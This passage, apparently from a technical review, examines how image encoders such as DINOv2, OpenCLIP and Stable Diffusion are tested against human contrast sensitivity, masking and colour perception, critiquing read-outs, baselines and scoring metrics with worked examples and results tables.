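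An earlier paper, *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders* (Li, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2022), used a more direct read-out. Its autoencoders, some of them trained to remove blur and noise, output images, so the paper measured sensitivity at each frequency as a grating's amplitude in the output divided by its amplitude in the input. Later papers describe this as a Euclidean distance. The two descriptions agree if the network turns a uniform grey image into a uniform grey image, because the distance between a grating and its uniform mean is proportional to the grating's amplitude. The method assumes that a pattern is visible to the extent that the network reproduces it, so a network that copied its input perfectly would be equally sensitive to all frequencies.

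None of these measures gives a threshold. A network without random variation returns the same numbers each time for the same image, so any difference above zero could count as detection. People have thresholds partly because signals in their visual system vary at random, and *Internal noise sources limiting contrast sensitivity* analyses human contrast sensitivity in terms of such noise. To get a threshold from a network, the tester must choose a cut-off or add noise to the network.

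Adding noise can change the conclusion of a comparison. *The importance of contrast features in rat vision* compared rats with AlexNet, an early object-recognition network, by training a classifier on the network's activity. The classifier made no errors on the ten training images, whereas the rats made many. When the researchers added enough noise to match the rats' accuracy on those images, the classifier was right on at most about 65% of new images, and for some layers it was close to chance.

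### Training a classifier to detect contrast

Another option is to train a small program to make the observer's decision from the features. Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023), in *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, did this for 240 networks that other tasks had already trained. osculari's *Quick start*, the guide to a software package that generalises the method, sets out the steps:

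1. Choose a layer of the network and freeze the network's weights.
2. Show pairs of images that differ in contrast, and train a linear classifier on the features of both to pick the one with more contrast. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.
3. Show pairs that consist of a grating and a uniform grey image, and adjust the grating's contrast until the classifier picks it about 75% of the time.
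4. Repeat this for each spatial frequency, and take the inverse of each threshold as the sensitivity.
5. Divide the whole curve by its highest value.

The procedure resembles a human forced-choice experiment and yields a real threshold. But the last step removes the absolute level, so the curve cannot show whether the network needs ten times as much contrast as a person. The guide's example also trains the classifier only on contrasts from 4% to 100%. People can detect gratings well below 4%, so a comparison at human thresholds would test the classifier outside its training range.

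Akbarinia and colleagues found curves with human-like features in every type of network. The curves closest to human ones came from networks trained for low-level tasks such as removing noise. Cai and colleagues object that a classifier trained to compare contrasts adds its own bias. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues similarly argue that the method mixes the network's perception with the classifier's performance.

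The objection is serious because a classifier can use information that the network itself does not use. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* gives the retina as an example. The retina's signals contain everything a person needs for any visual task, so a sufficiently powerful read-out could perform the task from them alone, but the retina is a poor model of the rest of the brain.

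A simulation supports this argument. *Limits on Human Contrast Sensitivity Imposed by the Initial Visual Encoding* modelled the optics of the eye, the cones and the retinal cells that send signals to the brain, and then trained a classifier on the simulated signals. The classifier reproduced core features of human contrast sensitivity, although the simulation included no model of the cortex. Human-like sensitivity curves from a classifier are therefore weak evidence that a network's later layers work like the later stages of human vision.

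Classifiers also differ in which patterns they detect well. Reith and Wandell (2020) trained a convolutional network to detect patterns and compared it with an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of the available information. The network matched the ideal observer for some patterns but performed far worse for certain complex textures. If a tester used such a network as a read-out, the sensitivity curve would partly reflect those weaknesses.

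A simple classifier makes it easier to attribute a result to the network. *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy* uses linear classifiers, arguing that because they add no complex operations, their performance indicates how much information a layer holds. Their performance does not show whether the network uses that information. Results can also vary between linear classifiers trained on the same layer. For *Gloss perception*, researchers trained five linear classifiers on each tested layer of two networks to tell glossy surfaces from less glossy ones. For one network, the classifiers' agreement with people varied more between training runs in early layers than in late ones. A tester who trains only one classifier per layer cannot separate such variation from a real difference between layers.

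Even a very simple read-out can account for most of a network's apparent success. *Physical Neural Networks Need Nonlinearity, Amplification, and Suppression for Learning* (2026) examined a physical network that performs only linear operations. The read-out assigned each input to the class whose average output was closest to the network's output for that input. Most of the success came from this comparison, which was made outside the network, and the network itself contributed little.

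### A control without a network

A tester can estimate how much the read-out contributes to a score by applying it without a network. Cai and colleagues include a "No Encoder" baseline, which appears to calculate the angle directly from the images. On the contrast-matching test, only one image encoder had a smaller error than this baseline.

For a grating and a uniform image with the same mean, the tangent of the angle between their pixel vectors is the standard deviation of the grating's pixel values divided by their mean. The angle therefore depends on the grating's contrast and hardly at all on its spatial frequency. Under this read-out, gratings of different frequencies match when their contrasts are equal, which is also what people report for high-contrast gratings. The read-out thus produces contrast constancy without an encoder, so an encoder that only preserved this property would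 score well, and one that scores worse has lost it.

The baseline also scored 0.90 out of 1 on the patch-size test. A larger patch changes more pixels, which increases the angle, and people see larger patches more easily. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence about the encoder unless it is clearly higher than the baseline's.

### Single units and spoken answers

Instead of combining all the features, a tester can record the response of a single unit or channel, as a physiologist records a cell. This removes the need to choose a distance measure and preserves the sign of the response, which a distance loses. The sign distinguishes a channel that responds positively to red and negatively to green from one that responds positively to both. The method assumes that the chosen unit plays the same role as a known mechanism in human vision. In a network with thousands of units, some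 will probably resemble human cells by chance, so the tester should state how many units they examined.

With a vision-language model, the tester can ask whether the image contains a pattern. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues prefer this method because it needs no classifier, distance measure or access to the network's internal activity. It tests the whole system, including the language model. The tester has to assume that a "yes" depends on the image, although bias and the wording of the question can also affect the answer.

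### Which layer?

A network processes an image through many layers, and the tester can apply any of these read-outs, except the spoken answer, after any layer. In the study by Akbarinia and colleagues, human-like curves appeared in the early layers of some networks and in the middle or final layers of others.

*A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* tests colour in the four-stage model of Martinez-Garcia and colleagues, whose first layer is designed to have one luminance channel and two opponent colour channels. The model's sensitivity to wavelength matches the human curves when it is read from this layer. In the last layer, the first channel still responds positively to all wavelengths and the other two are still opponent, but the curves have clearly changed shape. A tester who examined only the last layer would conclude that the model had no human-like colour channels.

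Being free to choose the layer and read-out also makes it easier to find agreement with human data. Twelve layers and six read-outs give 72 combinations, and the best result will usually look better than a typical one. Brain-Score reduces this problem by using separate data to decide which layer to compare with which brain area. A tester could likewise choose the layer and read-out with one set of stimuli and report the score on another. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* provides contrast sensitivity curves for its three models from every layer and with six read-outs, so readers can see how much the choice matters.

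### Copying the human experiment or idealising it

The tester must also decide how closely to copy the human procedure. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* illustrates this choice with spectral sensitivity, the sensitivity to light of each wavelength.

In one procedure used with people, the observer adjusts the energy of a coloured light until it looks as bright as a fixed reference. The less energy the match needs, the higher the sensitivity. A literal copy of this procedure for a network searches for the energy at which its response to each wavelength equals its response to the reference. An idealised version shows the network every wavelength at the same energy and measures how far each response is from a common baseline.

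The literal and idealised methods agree if the response is proportional to energy, but most networks are nonlinear. Suppose a channel's response is the square root of the product of sensitivity and energy, with a sensitivity of 1 at 555 nanometres and 0.5 at 610. At 610, a match takes twice as much energy as at 555, so the literal method gives the correct sensitivity of 0.5. The idealised method compares responses at equal energies and gives √0.5, or about 0.71, so its curve is too broad. Weak lights on a constant background reduce the error, because small changes in a smooth response are roughly proportional to the change in energy.

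The literal method isn't always better, because it requires a search for every wavelength and a choice of the layer at which responses must match. It can also build the human result into the procedure, as Vila-Tomás and colleagues showed for colour cancellation, where a network that did no processing produced human-like curves. Running any copied procedure on such a network first is a useful check.

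### Four ways to score agreement

Once the tester has visibility values, a score summarises how well they agree with human data. Cai and colleagues could not simply compare the values of S at the human thresholds, because some models have an S of 0 at most points near threshold. They check instead whether S rises in the same way around the human threshold under all conditions. At each of 20 frequencies, they multiply the human threshold contrast by ten factors between 0.5 and 2,

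mᵢ = 0.5 × 4^((i−1)/9), for i from 1 to 10.

This gives 200 pairs of images. The score is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the factors with the order of the 200 values of S. If S depends only on how far the contrast is above or below the human threshold, the score is 1.

Models without any human-like preference for frequency can still score well above 0. Suppose the human threshold is 0.5% at one frequency and 5% at another, and the tester multiplies each threshold by 0.5, 1 and 2 to set the contrasts. A model that responds only to contrast will rank all three patterns at the second frequency above all three at the first. But its response still rises with the factor within each frequency, so the rank correlation between response and factor is 0.48. The baseline without an encoder scores 0.47 on the actual test with black-and-white Gabor patches. The read-out alone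 can therefore be expected to score roughly 0.5 on this test.

The score uses only ranks, so dividing S by 1,000 or squaring it does not change the result. The score therefore does not measure the model's absolute sensitivity or how steeply visibility rises with contrast. It also does not cover patterns with more than twice the threshold contrast.

For the matching of visible gratings, Cai and colleagues find the contrast at which a test grating has the same angle from a uniform image as the reference grating. They then calculate the root mean square error between the model's matches and the human ones:

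RMSE = √{(1/n) Σ (log c_model − log c_human)²}.

The logarithm turns errors into ratios, so a match at 20% contrast instead of 10% counts as much as one at 2% instead of 1%. If the logarithms have base 10, each of these errors is 0.30, and the baseline's error of 0.266 means its matches are typically off by a factor of 1.8.

Without logarithms, the largest sensitivities dominate the error score. If people have a sensitivity of 200 at one frequency and 10 at another, and a model has 100 and 1, the errors are 100 and 9. On a logarithmic scale, the second error is more than three times the first. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues report errors in units of sensitivity, so their figures mostly reflect the frequencies around the peak of human sensitivity.

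The error measures absolute differences but not their pattern. A model whose matches are all twice the human value has the same error as one whose matches are twice the human value at half of the frequencies and half the human value at the rest, but only the first model's curve has the correct shape. Testers can also remove the absolute level before calculating the error. Li and colleagues did this by fitting two free scale factors, so their error is a poor measure of overall sensitivity. A single error for all colour channels can also hide a poor fit in one of them.

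*A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* uses the Pearson correlation where human values are available. This correlation measures how close the relationship between two sets of values is to a straight line. It ignores overall scale, so the test calculates one correlation for a whole group of curves instead of one for each curve.

Suppose human sensitivities at three frequencies are 100, 200 and 100 for black and white, and 60, 40 and 20 for red and green. A model gives 10, 20 and 10 for black and white, and 30, 20 and 10 for red and green. Each model curve correlates perfectly with its human counterpart, but the model is far too sensitive to colour relative to black and white. When all six values are correlated together, the correlation falls to 0.05.

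The Pearson correlation can still be high when a model's response curve has the wrong shape. Human response to strong contrast grows roughly as contrast to the power of 0.4, so the curve flattens as contrast rises. A straight line doesn't flatten, yet its correlation with this curve is 0.98 at ten equally spaced contrasts from 0.1 to 1.

For effects such as masking, where only the order of the curves is known, the same test uses Kendall's rank correlation,

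τ = (C − D)/(C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of curves in the correct order and D the number in the wrong order. With five background strengths there are ten pairs, and swapping two neighbouring curves gives a τ of 0.8. The tester can repeat this at several contrasts. Like any rank correlation, it ignores how far apart the curves are, and it does not show whether each curve is S-shaped or straight.

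### Why an average depends on the choice of tests

The scores for each property can be averaged to rank the models. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* does this, as Brain-Score does, but warns that the choice of properties is always somewhat arbitrary. The four-stage vision model averages 0.68, and the two networks trained on data average 0.26 and 0.20. The four-stage model's lead over both networks is statistically significant, but the difference between the two networks is not.

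The three masking properties share the same Pearson scores because all three use the same unmasked curves. A model that fits those curves well is therefore credited three times in the average.

Cai and colleagues' published scores for individual tests show how an average can reverse a ranking. The table compares the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a small version of DINOv2 on the eight tests that use Spearman's correlation, six on detection and two on masking.

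| How the tests are averaged | Stable Diffusion 1.5 encoder | Small DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| All eight tests, equal weight | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Detection and masking, half the weight each | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Six tests, leaving out the two colour tests | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The Stable Diffusion encoder is slightly ahead only when every test has the same weight, mainly because it does well on the two colour tests. If masking counts for half of the total, or colour is left out, DINOv2 is clearly ahead. All three weightings are defensible, so the tester should justify the weights and set them before seeing the scores. The contrast-matching score can't be included in this average as it stands, because it is an error, for which lower is better. To include it, the tester would have to decide what rank correlation to treat as equivalent to a given error.

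## How closely do image encoders match human sensitivity to contrast and colour?

In the nine tests by Cai and colleagues, image encoders match human perception best on masking and worst on faint patterns against a plain background. On seven of the nine, comparing the images directly, without a network, scores better than the median encoder.

The 45 entries in the results are 43 encoders, the quality metric ColorVideoVDP and the "No Encoder" baseline. The encoders come from seven families: DINO, its successor DINOv2, OpenCLIP, SAM, SAM-2, the masked autoencoder (MAE) and Stable Diffusion (versions 1.5 and XL). SAM and SAM-2 learned to outline objects, and MAE learned to fill in hidden parts of photographs.

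The table shows the scores of the baseline, the median encoder, the best encoder and ColorVideoVDP on each test. The last column counts the encoders that beat the baseline. The contrast matching scores are errors, so lower is better. In names such as ViT-B/14, the letter gives the size of the vision transformer and the number gives the width in pixels of the image squares it processes. "Reg" marks versions with registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image.

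| Test | No encoder | Median encoder | Best encoder | ColorVideoVDP | Encoders ahead of baseline (of 43) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey Gabor patches | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.59 (OpenCLIP ViT-L/14) | 0.55 | 9 |
| Grey noise | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.66 (OpenCLIP ViT-B/32) | 0.78 | 17 |
| Red-green Gabor patches | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.84 (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 0.75 | 5 |
| Yellow-violet Gabor patches | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.81 (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 0.93 | 9 |
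| Luminance | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.63 (MAE ViT-H) | 0.90 | 32 |
| Patch size | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.97 (SAM ViT-B) | 0.89 | 21 |
| Masking by a grating | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.95 (DINOv2 ViT-B/14 reg) | 0.74 | 17 |
| Masking by noise | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.98 (DINOv2 ViT-L/14 reg) | 0.76 | 24 |
| Contrast matching (error) | 0.2657 | 0.4472 | 0.2595 (DINOv2 ViT-L/14 reg) | 0.2604 | 1 |

### Faint patterns on a plain background

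On grey Gabor patches, 34 of the 43 encoders score below the baseline. The baseline responds to contrast but hardly to spatial frequency, so an encoder that scores lower is probably most sensitive to frequencies other than the ones people see best.

Cai and colleagues also plotted the responses of one large, capable model from each family. In a human-like model, patterns at the human threshold would all produce the same small response, whatever their frequency. None of the models did this. DINOv2 and the Stable Diffusion encoder responded most strongly to medium frequencies, as people do, but the Stable Diffusion encoder lost far more sensitivity at low frequencies. OpenCLIP and SAM-2 responded irregularly.

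Reduced sensitivity to coarse, low-frequency patterns may be useful. In people, nerve cells inhibit their neighbours, which weakens the response to gradual changes across an image, such as those caused by uneven lighting. Cai and colleagues suggest that encoders with lower sensitivity to low frequencies may have learned a similar way to ignore lighting.

Coloured patterns produced even less regular responses. People stay sensitive to colour at low frequencies, but the plotted encoders showed no such shift towards coarse patterns. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the best scores on both colour tests and outperformed ColorVideoVDP on red-green. The encoder of Stable Diffusion XL, a later version, scored only 0.38 on red-green and 0.31 on yellow-violet.

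ColorVideoVDP scores only 0.55 on grey Gabor patches, even though it contains castleCSF, the same formula that supplies the human thresholds. This suggests a problem with the test itself. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.89 for the same metric on a similar detection test. That test used images of 1920 by 1080 pixels instead of 224 by 224, a mean luminance of 21.4 cd/m² instead of 100, and a higher resolution where fine patterns needed it. Any of these changes could have raised the score. The small images may therefore have lowered the encoders' scores too, and 0.55 is not the best that a human-like model could achieve.

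### Dim images and the sRGB curve

The encoders lose sensitivity in dim images faster than people do, and the sRGB curve could produce much of this effect before any training.

On the assumed 400 cd/m² display, a contrast of 1% changes the pixel value about 76 times less at 0.1 cd/m² than at 100 cd/m². If the square-root law of dim light held over this whole range, human sensitivity would fall by a factor of about 32. The actual loss is smaller because the law does not hold in bright light. A network that responded in proportion to differences in pixel value would therefore lose sensitivity faster than people do as luminance falls.

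The baseline behaves differently because the angle depends on the size of a change relative to the mean. If the baseline uses sRGB values, a contrast of 1% changes them by 0.46% of their mean at 100 cd/m² and by 1% at 1 cd/m². The baseline is then about twice as sensitive in the dimmer image, whereas people are more sensitive in the brighter one. This fits its low score of 0.42 on the luminance test.

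Encoders normally subtract a constant from every pixel before processing. The features of a dark image therefore do not start near zero, and the response probably depends more on the absolute change in pixel value. This step alone could explain why 32 encoders beat the baseline on this test. Measuring what an encoder has learned about luminance would require a second baseline that applies the same normalisation to the pixels.

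sRGB coding cannot explain the baseline's results on the other grey tests. In each of them, all the patterns share one mean luminance, so the curve treats every spatial frequency alike.

### Masking

Encoders match people much more closely when a background masks the pattern. Seven of the eight DINOv2 models beat ColorVideoVDP on masking by a grating, and all eight beat it on masking by noise. DINOv2 ViT-B/14 with registers scores above 0.95 on both. OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-2B, scores 0.88 for gratings and 0.96 for noise. The baseline, which compares pixels directly, scores 0.51 and 0.67, so pixel comparison does not account for these results.

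Many encoders do not score well on masking. All three SAM models and three of the four SAM-2 models score below the baseline on both masking tests. Most of the original DINO models score below it on the grating test.

Cai and colleagues suggest that the training images may explain this, since photographs are full of textures that hide other details but rarely contain barely visible patterns on a uniform field. A comparison within the OpenCLIP family supports a role for training. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scores 0.40 on masking by a grating, while the same architecture trained on LAION-2B scores 0.88. The two versions of ViT-B/16 differ much less, at 0.43 and 0.52, so more data does not guarantee human-like masking.

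Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, used a small DINOv2 model to build a measure of how different two images look. They took the features after the first of the network's 12 processing blocks, calculated how strongly a small change in each direction of this feature space would affect the final output, and kept the 64 most influential of the 384 directions. On a database of photographs with added distortions, the measure had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's quality ratings, compared with 0.78 for the full set of early features and 0.74 for the final output.

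Saini and colleagues then calculated how sensitive the measure is to small changes in different parts of a photograph. Sensitivity was lower where the photograph had more local contrast, with a rank correlation of −0.86. Human sensitivity also falls in this way, an effect called masking, and nobody trained the encoder to reproduce it. They did not compare how much sensitivity fell with measured human thresholds, so the result supports a match in direction only.

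Their measure is also less sensitive to colour changes than to blur with the same pixel error, as people are. This agreement is weaker evidence about the encoder because the measure's first step blurs colour, based on what is known about human vision.

### Contrast matching and patch size

Only one encoder, the DINOv2 ViT-L/14 with registers, beats the baseline on contrast matching, and its lead is negligible (an error of 0.2595 against 0.2657). If the errors are base-10 logarithms, matches by this encoder and the baseline are typically off by a factor of about 1.8, compared with 2.8 for the median encoder and 5.3 for the worst, an OpenCLIP ResNet-50. Even ColorVideoVDP improves on the baseline by only 0.005.

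The read-out alone produces contrast constancy, so the baseline's error comes mostly from the faint patterns, for which people's matches do depend on frequency. The baseline row shows that DINOv2 may only have preserved contrast constancy rather than learned it.

Cai and colleagues found partial contrast constancy in DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. Both weakened the finest patterns less than human vision does, but they weakened patterns below 1 cycle per degree too. DINO and SAM-2 were unstable across spatial frequencies, and the Stable Diffusion encoder strongly suppressed coarse patterns.

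The patch-size test separates the models poorly, since the baseline, the median encoder and ColorVideoVDP all score about 0.9. Cai and colleagues judge from the plots that DINOv2 benefits from a larger patch about as much as humans do, while DINO and SAM-2 benefit too little. The scores don't fit this judgement, because several DINO and SAM-2 models score above 0.95, while DINOv2 models with registers score between 0.48 and 0.69.

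### The same tests on image-quality metrics

Hammou and colleagues applied similar tests to 34 metrics that engineers use to judge images and video. They assumed a display with a peak luminance of 100 cd/m², so their scores are not directly comparable with those for encoders. They too included measures that work pixel by pixel and ignore spatial frequency. Two of these, PSNR-Y (which measures luminance error) and the CIEDE2000 colour-difference formula, each score 0.43 on contrast detection.

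None of the seven metrics based on deep learning reaches that score, and the best gets 0.40. The Structural Similarity index scores 0.06 because it reacts far too strongly to the finest patterns. MS-SSIM, a version that also analyses the image at coarser scales, scores 0.68.

Some of the deep metrics are among the best on masking. LPIPS compares the features of an object-recognition network and weights them to fit people's judgements of similarity. Its AlexNet version scores 0.88 with a grating mask and 0.84 with a noise mask, and its VGG version scores 0.62 and 0.90. ColorVideoVDP scores 0.70 and 0.57. Nobody trained LPIPS on masking data, so this result agrees with the one for DINOv2 and OpenCLIP.

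Two other deep metrics, AHIQ and TOPIQ, responded abnormally to low-contrast patterns. Hammou and colleagues suspect this is because transformers are not sensitive enough to small changes in contrast. That explanation is doubtful for transformers in general, because DINOv2, which is also a transformer, scored well on masking.

Among the metrics with spatial processing, only MS-SSIM, NLPD, DSS and FLIP beat the pixel-by-pixel measures on contrast matching. Another test used grey, red-green and yellow-violet patterns that people had judged equally strong, so a perfect metric would give all three the same value. ColorVideoVDP comes close, with an error of 0.03. CIEDE2000, with an error of 0.59, gives too much weight to the grey patterns, and LPIPS gives too much to the coloured ones.

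Two newer versions of ColorVideoVDP add a neural network to improve its predictions of quality ratings, but both agree less well with the psychophysical data. In one version, the detection score fell from 0.89 to 0.67 and the colour-matching error rose from 0.03 to 0.34. In the other, the score fell to 0.26 and the error rose to 0.86. Training a network on top of a model of human vision can therefore make the model match human perception less closely.

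### Colour thresholds and a score below chance

Ehab and colleagues tested whether the colours that look similar to people are also similar for encoders. For each of 18 reference colours, they used an ellipse derived from CIEDE2000 to mark the colours that people cannot easily distinguish from it. They drew a circle around the reference colour with a radius equal to the ellipse's major axis, and sampled 250 colours inside the ellipse and 250 between the ellipse and the circle.

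The encoder processes a uniform patch of each colour. Its own region consists of the 250 colours whose features form the smallest angles with those of the reference colour. The score is the intersection over union, the number of colours in both regions divided by the number in at least one, so perfect agreement gives 1.

The best encoder, AIMv2, scored about 0.22 averaged over all reference colours and saturation levels. Ehab and colleagues conclude that encoders agree only weakly with human thresholds and that large-scale training does not naturally produce human-like thresholds.

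They do not report what a random choice would score, but their definition allows the calculation. Half of the 500 colours lie inside the ellipse, so a random pick of 250 contains on average 125 of them. The two regions then share 125 colours and together cover 250 + 250 − 125 = 375. The expected score is

125 / 375 = 1/3.

Random picks would mostly score between 0.29 and 0.37 on a single ellipse, and their average over many ellipses would be very close to 0.33. A score of 0.22 means only about 90 of the encoder's 250 colours are inside the ellipse, so the best encoder would do clearly worse than chance.

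That is hard to believe. Colours inside the ellipse surround the reference, so any encoder whose features change smoothly with colour should tend to place them closer to it than colours outside. Even choosing the 250 colours nearest to the reference in CIELAB would give a score of about 0.86 for an ellipse twice as long as it is wide.

One possible explanation is that the program spread the 500 colours evenly over the whole circle. An ellipse twice as long as it is wide covers one eighth of the circle, or about 62 colours. An encoder that picked 250 colours, including all 62, would score only 62/250, or 0.25, while a random choice of 250 would score about 0.11. A score of 0.22 would then be close to the maximum. This explanation is a guess, but it shows that the published score could reflect either very poor or very good agreement. Scoring CIELAB distance and a random choice with the same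 code would settle the question.

The score also leaves out the size of the thresholds, since the test compares the shape and direction of the regions. Every encoder's region contains exactly 250 colours, so an encoder that separates colours ten times more finely than people could receive the same score as one that separates them ten times more coarsely.

The maps of similarity around each reference colour are more informative. In all the encoders, similarity fell off faster in some directions than in others, and those directions changed with hue, as they do in people. For DINOv2 and the Perception Encoder, the maps were often oriented along the long axis of the human ellipse, though the boundaries differed. Agreement was usually lowest for blues.

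The comparison of training methods is weaker. Ehab and colleagues report that self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels, did best overall. But their list has 40 supervised encoders and only 12 others: six self-supervised, five trained with language and one from Stable Diffusion. They also call the Perception Encoder self-supervised in the results but list it among the encoders trained with language. Older supervised networks such as VGG16 scored about as well as much larger recent ones.

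### Different colour tests, different winners

Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, compared eleven encoders with how people name colours. Their human reference, COLIBRI, is based on a survey of 2,496 people and has 86 overlapping categories, so one colour can be partly red and partly dark red. For each pair of 330 standard colours, they calculated how much the two colours differ in their category memberships and in an encoder's features, then correlated the two sets of differences.

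Colour names are related to physical colour distance, so an encoder could do well by tracking distance alone. Igali and Shamoi therefore also calculated the correlation that remains after removing what CIEDE2000 explains, which partly serves as a trivial baseline. The two MAE encoders had the highest correlations, about 0.67 before the correction and 0.46 after it. The best of the other encoders reached 0.58 and 0.28. One OpenCLIP model fell from 0.44 to about zero, so colour distance accounted for essentially all of its agreement with colour names.

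Some encoders' scores depended on the type of stimulus. CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 0.40 on flat patches of colour and 0.56 on shaded spheres, while the MAE scores hardly changed. Tests on flat patches, which Ehab and colleagues used throughout, may therefore underestimate encoders trained on captioned photographs.

Agreement with colour names was high in the early layers of all eleven encoders. It declined towards the output in most of them, but not in MAE. Igali and Shamoi suggest that a network trained to reconstruct pixels has to keep colour information, but they note that the encoders also differ in training data and size.

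In the red-green and yellow-violet tests by Cai and colleagues, MAE is close to the median and Stable Diffusion 1.5 does best. Ehab and colleagues cite a study by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi in which only CLIP models matched the fine structure of people's similarity judgements for 93 colours. The four studies tested different encoders and measured different things: how visible a coloured pattern is, which neighbouring colours look alike, how people name colours, and how similar distant colours appear. An encoder's success on one of these measures is therefore poor evidence about how it would do on the others.

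### Newer encoders

Most of the encoders in these tests are no longer the latest of their kind. DINOv3 has succeeded DINOv2, SAM 3 has succeeded SAM-2, and Google's SigLIP 2 is now a leading encoder for matching images and text. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks encoders by how well language models perform when connected to them, and versions of SigLIP 2 hold the top nine places.

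Cai and colleagues tested none of these newer encoders, and their project page listed no later tests as of July 2026. The colour-threshold study includes AIMv2 and the Perception Encoder, but not SigLIP 2 or DINOv3. Igali and Shamoi tested SigLIP 2, which scored 0.54 for colour names and ranked in the middle of the eleven encoders they tested. None of these studies reports contrast sensitivity or colour thresholds for an encoder released in 2026.

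DINOv2 is still used, for example in the distance measure by Saini and colleagues, so its masking results apply to current software. They are a poor guide to its successor, because small changes within one model family can alter the scores a great deal. Adding registers to the DINOv2 ViT-B/14 raised its score for masking by noise from 0.85 to 0.95 and lowered its score for patch size from 0.92 to 0.48.

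## What can the shape and order of response curves show that a score misses?

DINOv2 scores lower on the patch-size test with registers, but a tester cannot tell from the score whether the response stopped growing with patch size, grew and then fell, or varied erratically. A plot of the response against patch size would show which.

For the qualitative check, the tester shows a model a graded series of stimuli, such as a pattern at increasing contrast, and repeats the series on several backgrounds. The tester plots the model's responses on each background as a curve, then checks whether the curves bend as human curves do, shift when the background changes, and fall in the same order as human curves.

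*MindSet* is based on a similar idea, that a test should check how a model responds to a change the experimenter makes. In a graded series the experimenter changes one thing at a time, so a curve that doesn't match the human one shows which change the model handles badly.

### Deriving the human curves by eye

*A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* derives the expected human curves from the stimuli themselves, and anyone with a screen can repeat the exercise. One set of stimuli is the grid of grey patches on lighter and lighter backgrounds. Every row contains the same patches, in equal steps of luminance. Each of the five rows has its own background, from 1 cd/m² at the top to 160 at the bottom. Five observations give the curves of brightness against luminance:

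1. In the top row, neighbouring patches look clearly different at the dark end and nearly alike at the light end. The luminance steps are equal, so the brightness curve must rise steeply and then level off.
2. Down any column the luminance of the patch stays the same, but the patch looks darker as the background gets lighter. Each curve therefore lies below the one for the row above.
3. For a given patch in the top row, the patch that looks equally bright in the second row lies further to the right. It needs more luminance to look the same, so the second curve shifts to the right.
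4. Brightness starts from zero in every row. A curve that starts at zero, stays low and climbs only at higher luminances has an S shape.
5. As the background gets lighter, the place where neighbouring patches differ most moves to the right too. The steepest part of the curve follows the luminance of the background, which is the crispening effect.

The same reasoning works for texture. In this grid, the contrast of a soft-edged patch of 4 cpd noise rises from 0 on the left to 0.3 on the right. The background is also 4 cpd noise, and its contrast rises from 0 in the top row to 0.25 in the bottom row. On the blank background, the first steps in patch contrast look bigger than the last ones, so the curve of visibility against contrast rises quickly and then levels off. Down each column, the patch becomes harder to see against its background, so each row's curve lies below the curve for the row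 above. An equally visible patch in a lower row is further to the right, so the curves also shift towards higher contrast.

Both introspection and recordings from V1 cells support these curves. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues reproduce V1 firing rates that follow a similar pattern, with a mask lowering a cell's response to a test pattern much more when the two share the same frequency and orientation. Introspection shows that the curve shifts to the right when the background gets stronger, but not by how much.

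### Divisive normalisation

A single operation, divisive normalisation, can produce curves that bend, shift and stack in this way. It divides each unit's input by a constant b plus the weighted activity of the units around it. This is the operation in the masking stage that Martinez-Garcia and colleagues repaired. Matteo Carandini and David Heeger have described it as a standard computation of the nervous system.

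Suppose b is 0.05, the sum includes the unit itself with a weight of 1, and the background excites only the unit's neighbours. A patch of contrast c then gives a response of c/(b + c + m), where m is the amount the background adds to the sum.

| Patch contrast | Response, blank background | Response, background with m = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

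The curve levels off because c appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The background lowers the curve and raises the contrast needed for half the maximum response from 0.05 to 0.30. Raising the inputs to a power above 1 before the division gives the curve its S shape.

### Three networks on ten properties

Vila-Tomás and colleagues ran the ten-property test on three small networks with divisive normalisation. BioMultiLayer is the four-stage model of Martinez-Garcia and colleagues. *Derivatives and Inverse of Cascaded Linear+Nonlinear Neural Models* (2017) describes each stage as a linear step followed by normalisation, which strengthens the response to weak inputs, such as dark areas or low contrasts, relative to strong ones. PerceptNet has a similar sequence of stages but learned its filters and normalisation from people's ratings of distorted images. Bio-UNet combines an encoder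 like PerceptNet's with a decoder, and learned to segment photographs by assigning every pixel to a class such as road or car.

For most properties, the read-out was the Euclidean distance between the response to a pattern on its background and the response to the background alone. The table summarises the response curves.

| Property | BioMultiLayer | PerceptNet | Bio-UNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Spectral sensitivity | Human-like in the first layer, distorted in the last | Luminance curve has two peaks; one colour channel barely responds | Noisy; colour channels unlike people's |
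| 2. Brightness | Bends and shifts in the last layer; no crispening in the first | Bends, but light backgrounds raise the curve | Noisy and in the wrong order |
| 2. Colour response | S-shaped with correct shifts, but too sharp on grey | Red-green straight; yellow-blue human-like | S-shaped with correct shifts, but noisy |
| 3. Black-and-white contrast sensitivity | Peaks near 4 cpd | Peaks at medium frequencies | Grows towards the finest patterns |
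| 4. Colour contrast sensitivity | Falls off at about 15 cpd | Peaks at medium frequencies; yellow-blue far too strong | Stronger than black and white at medium frequencies |
| 5. Receptive fields | Spots with surrounds, then striped filters of several sizes | Oriented filters, all of one size | Large blobs with no clear stripes or colour |
| 6. Contrast response | Levels off | Straight or accelerating for black and white | Levels off for colour |
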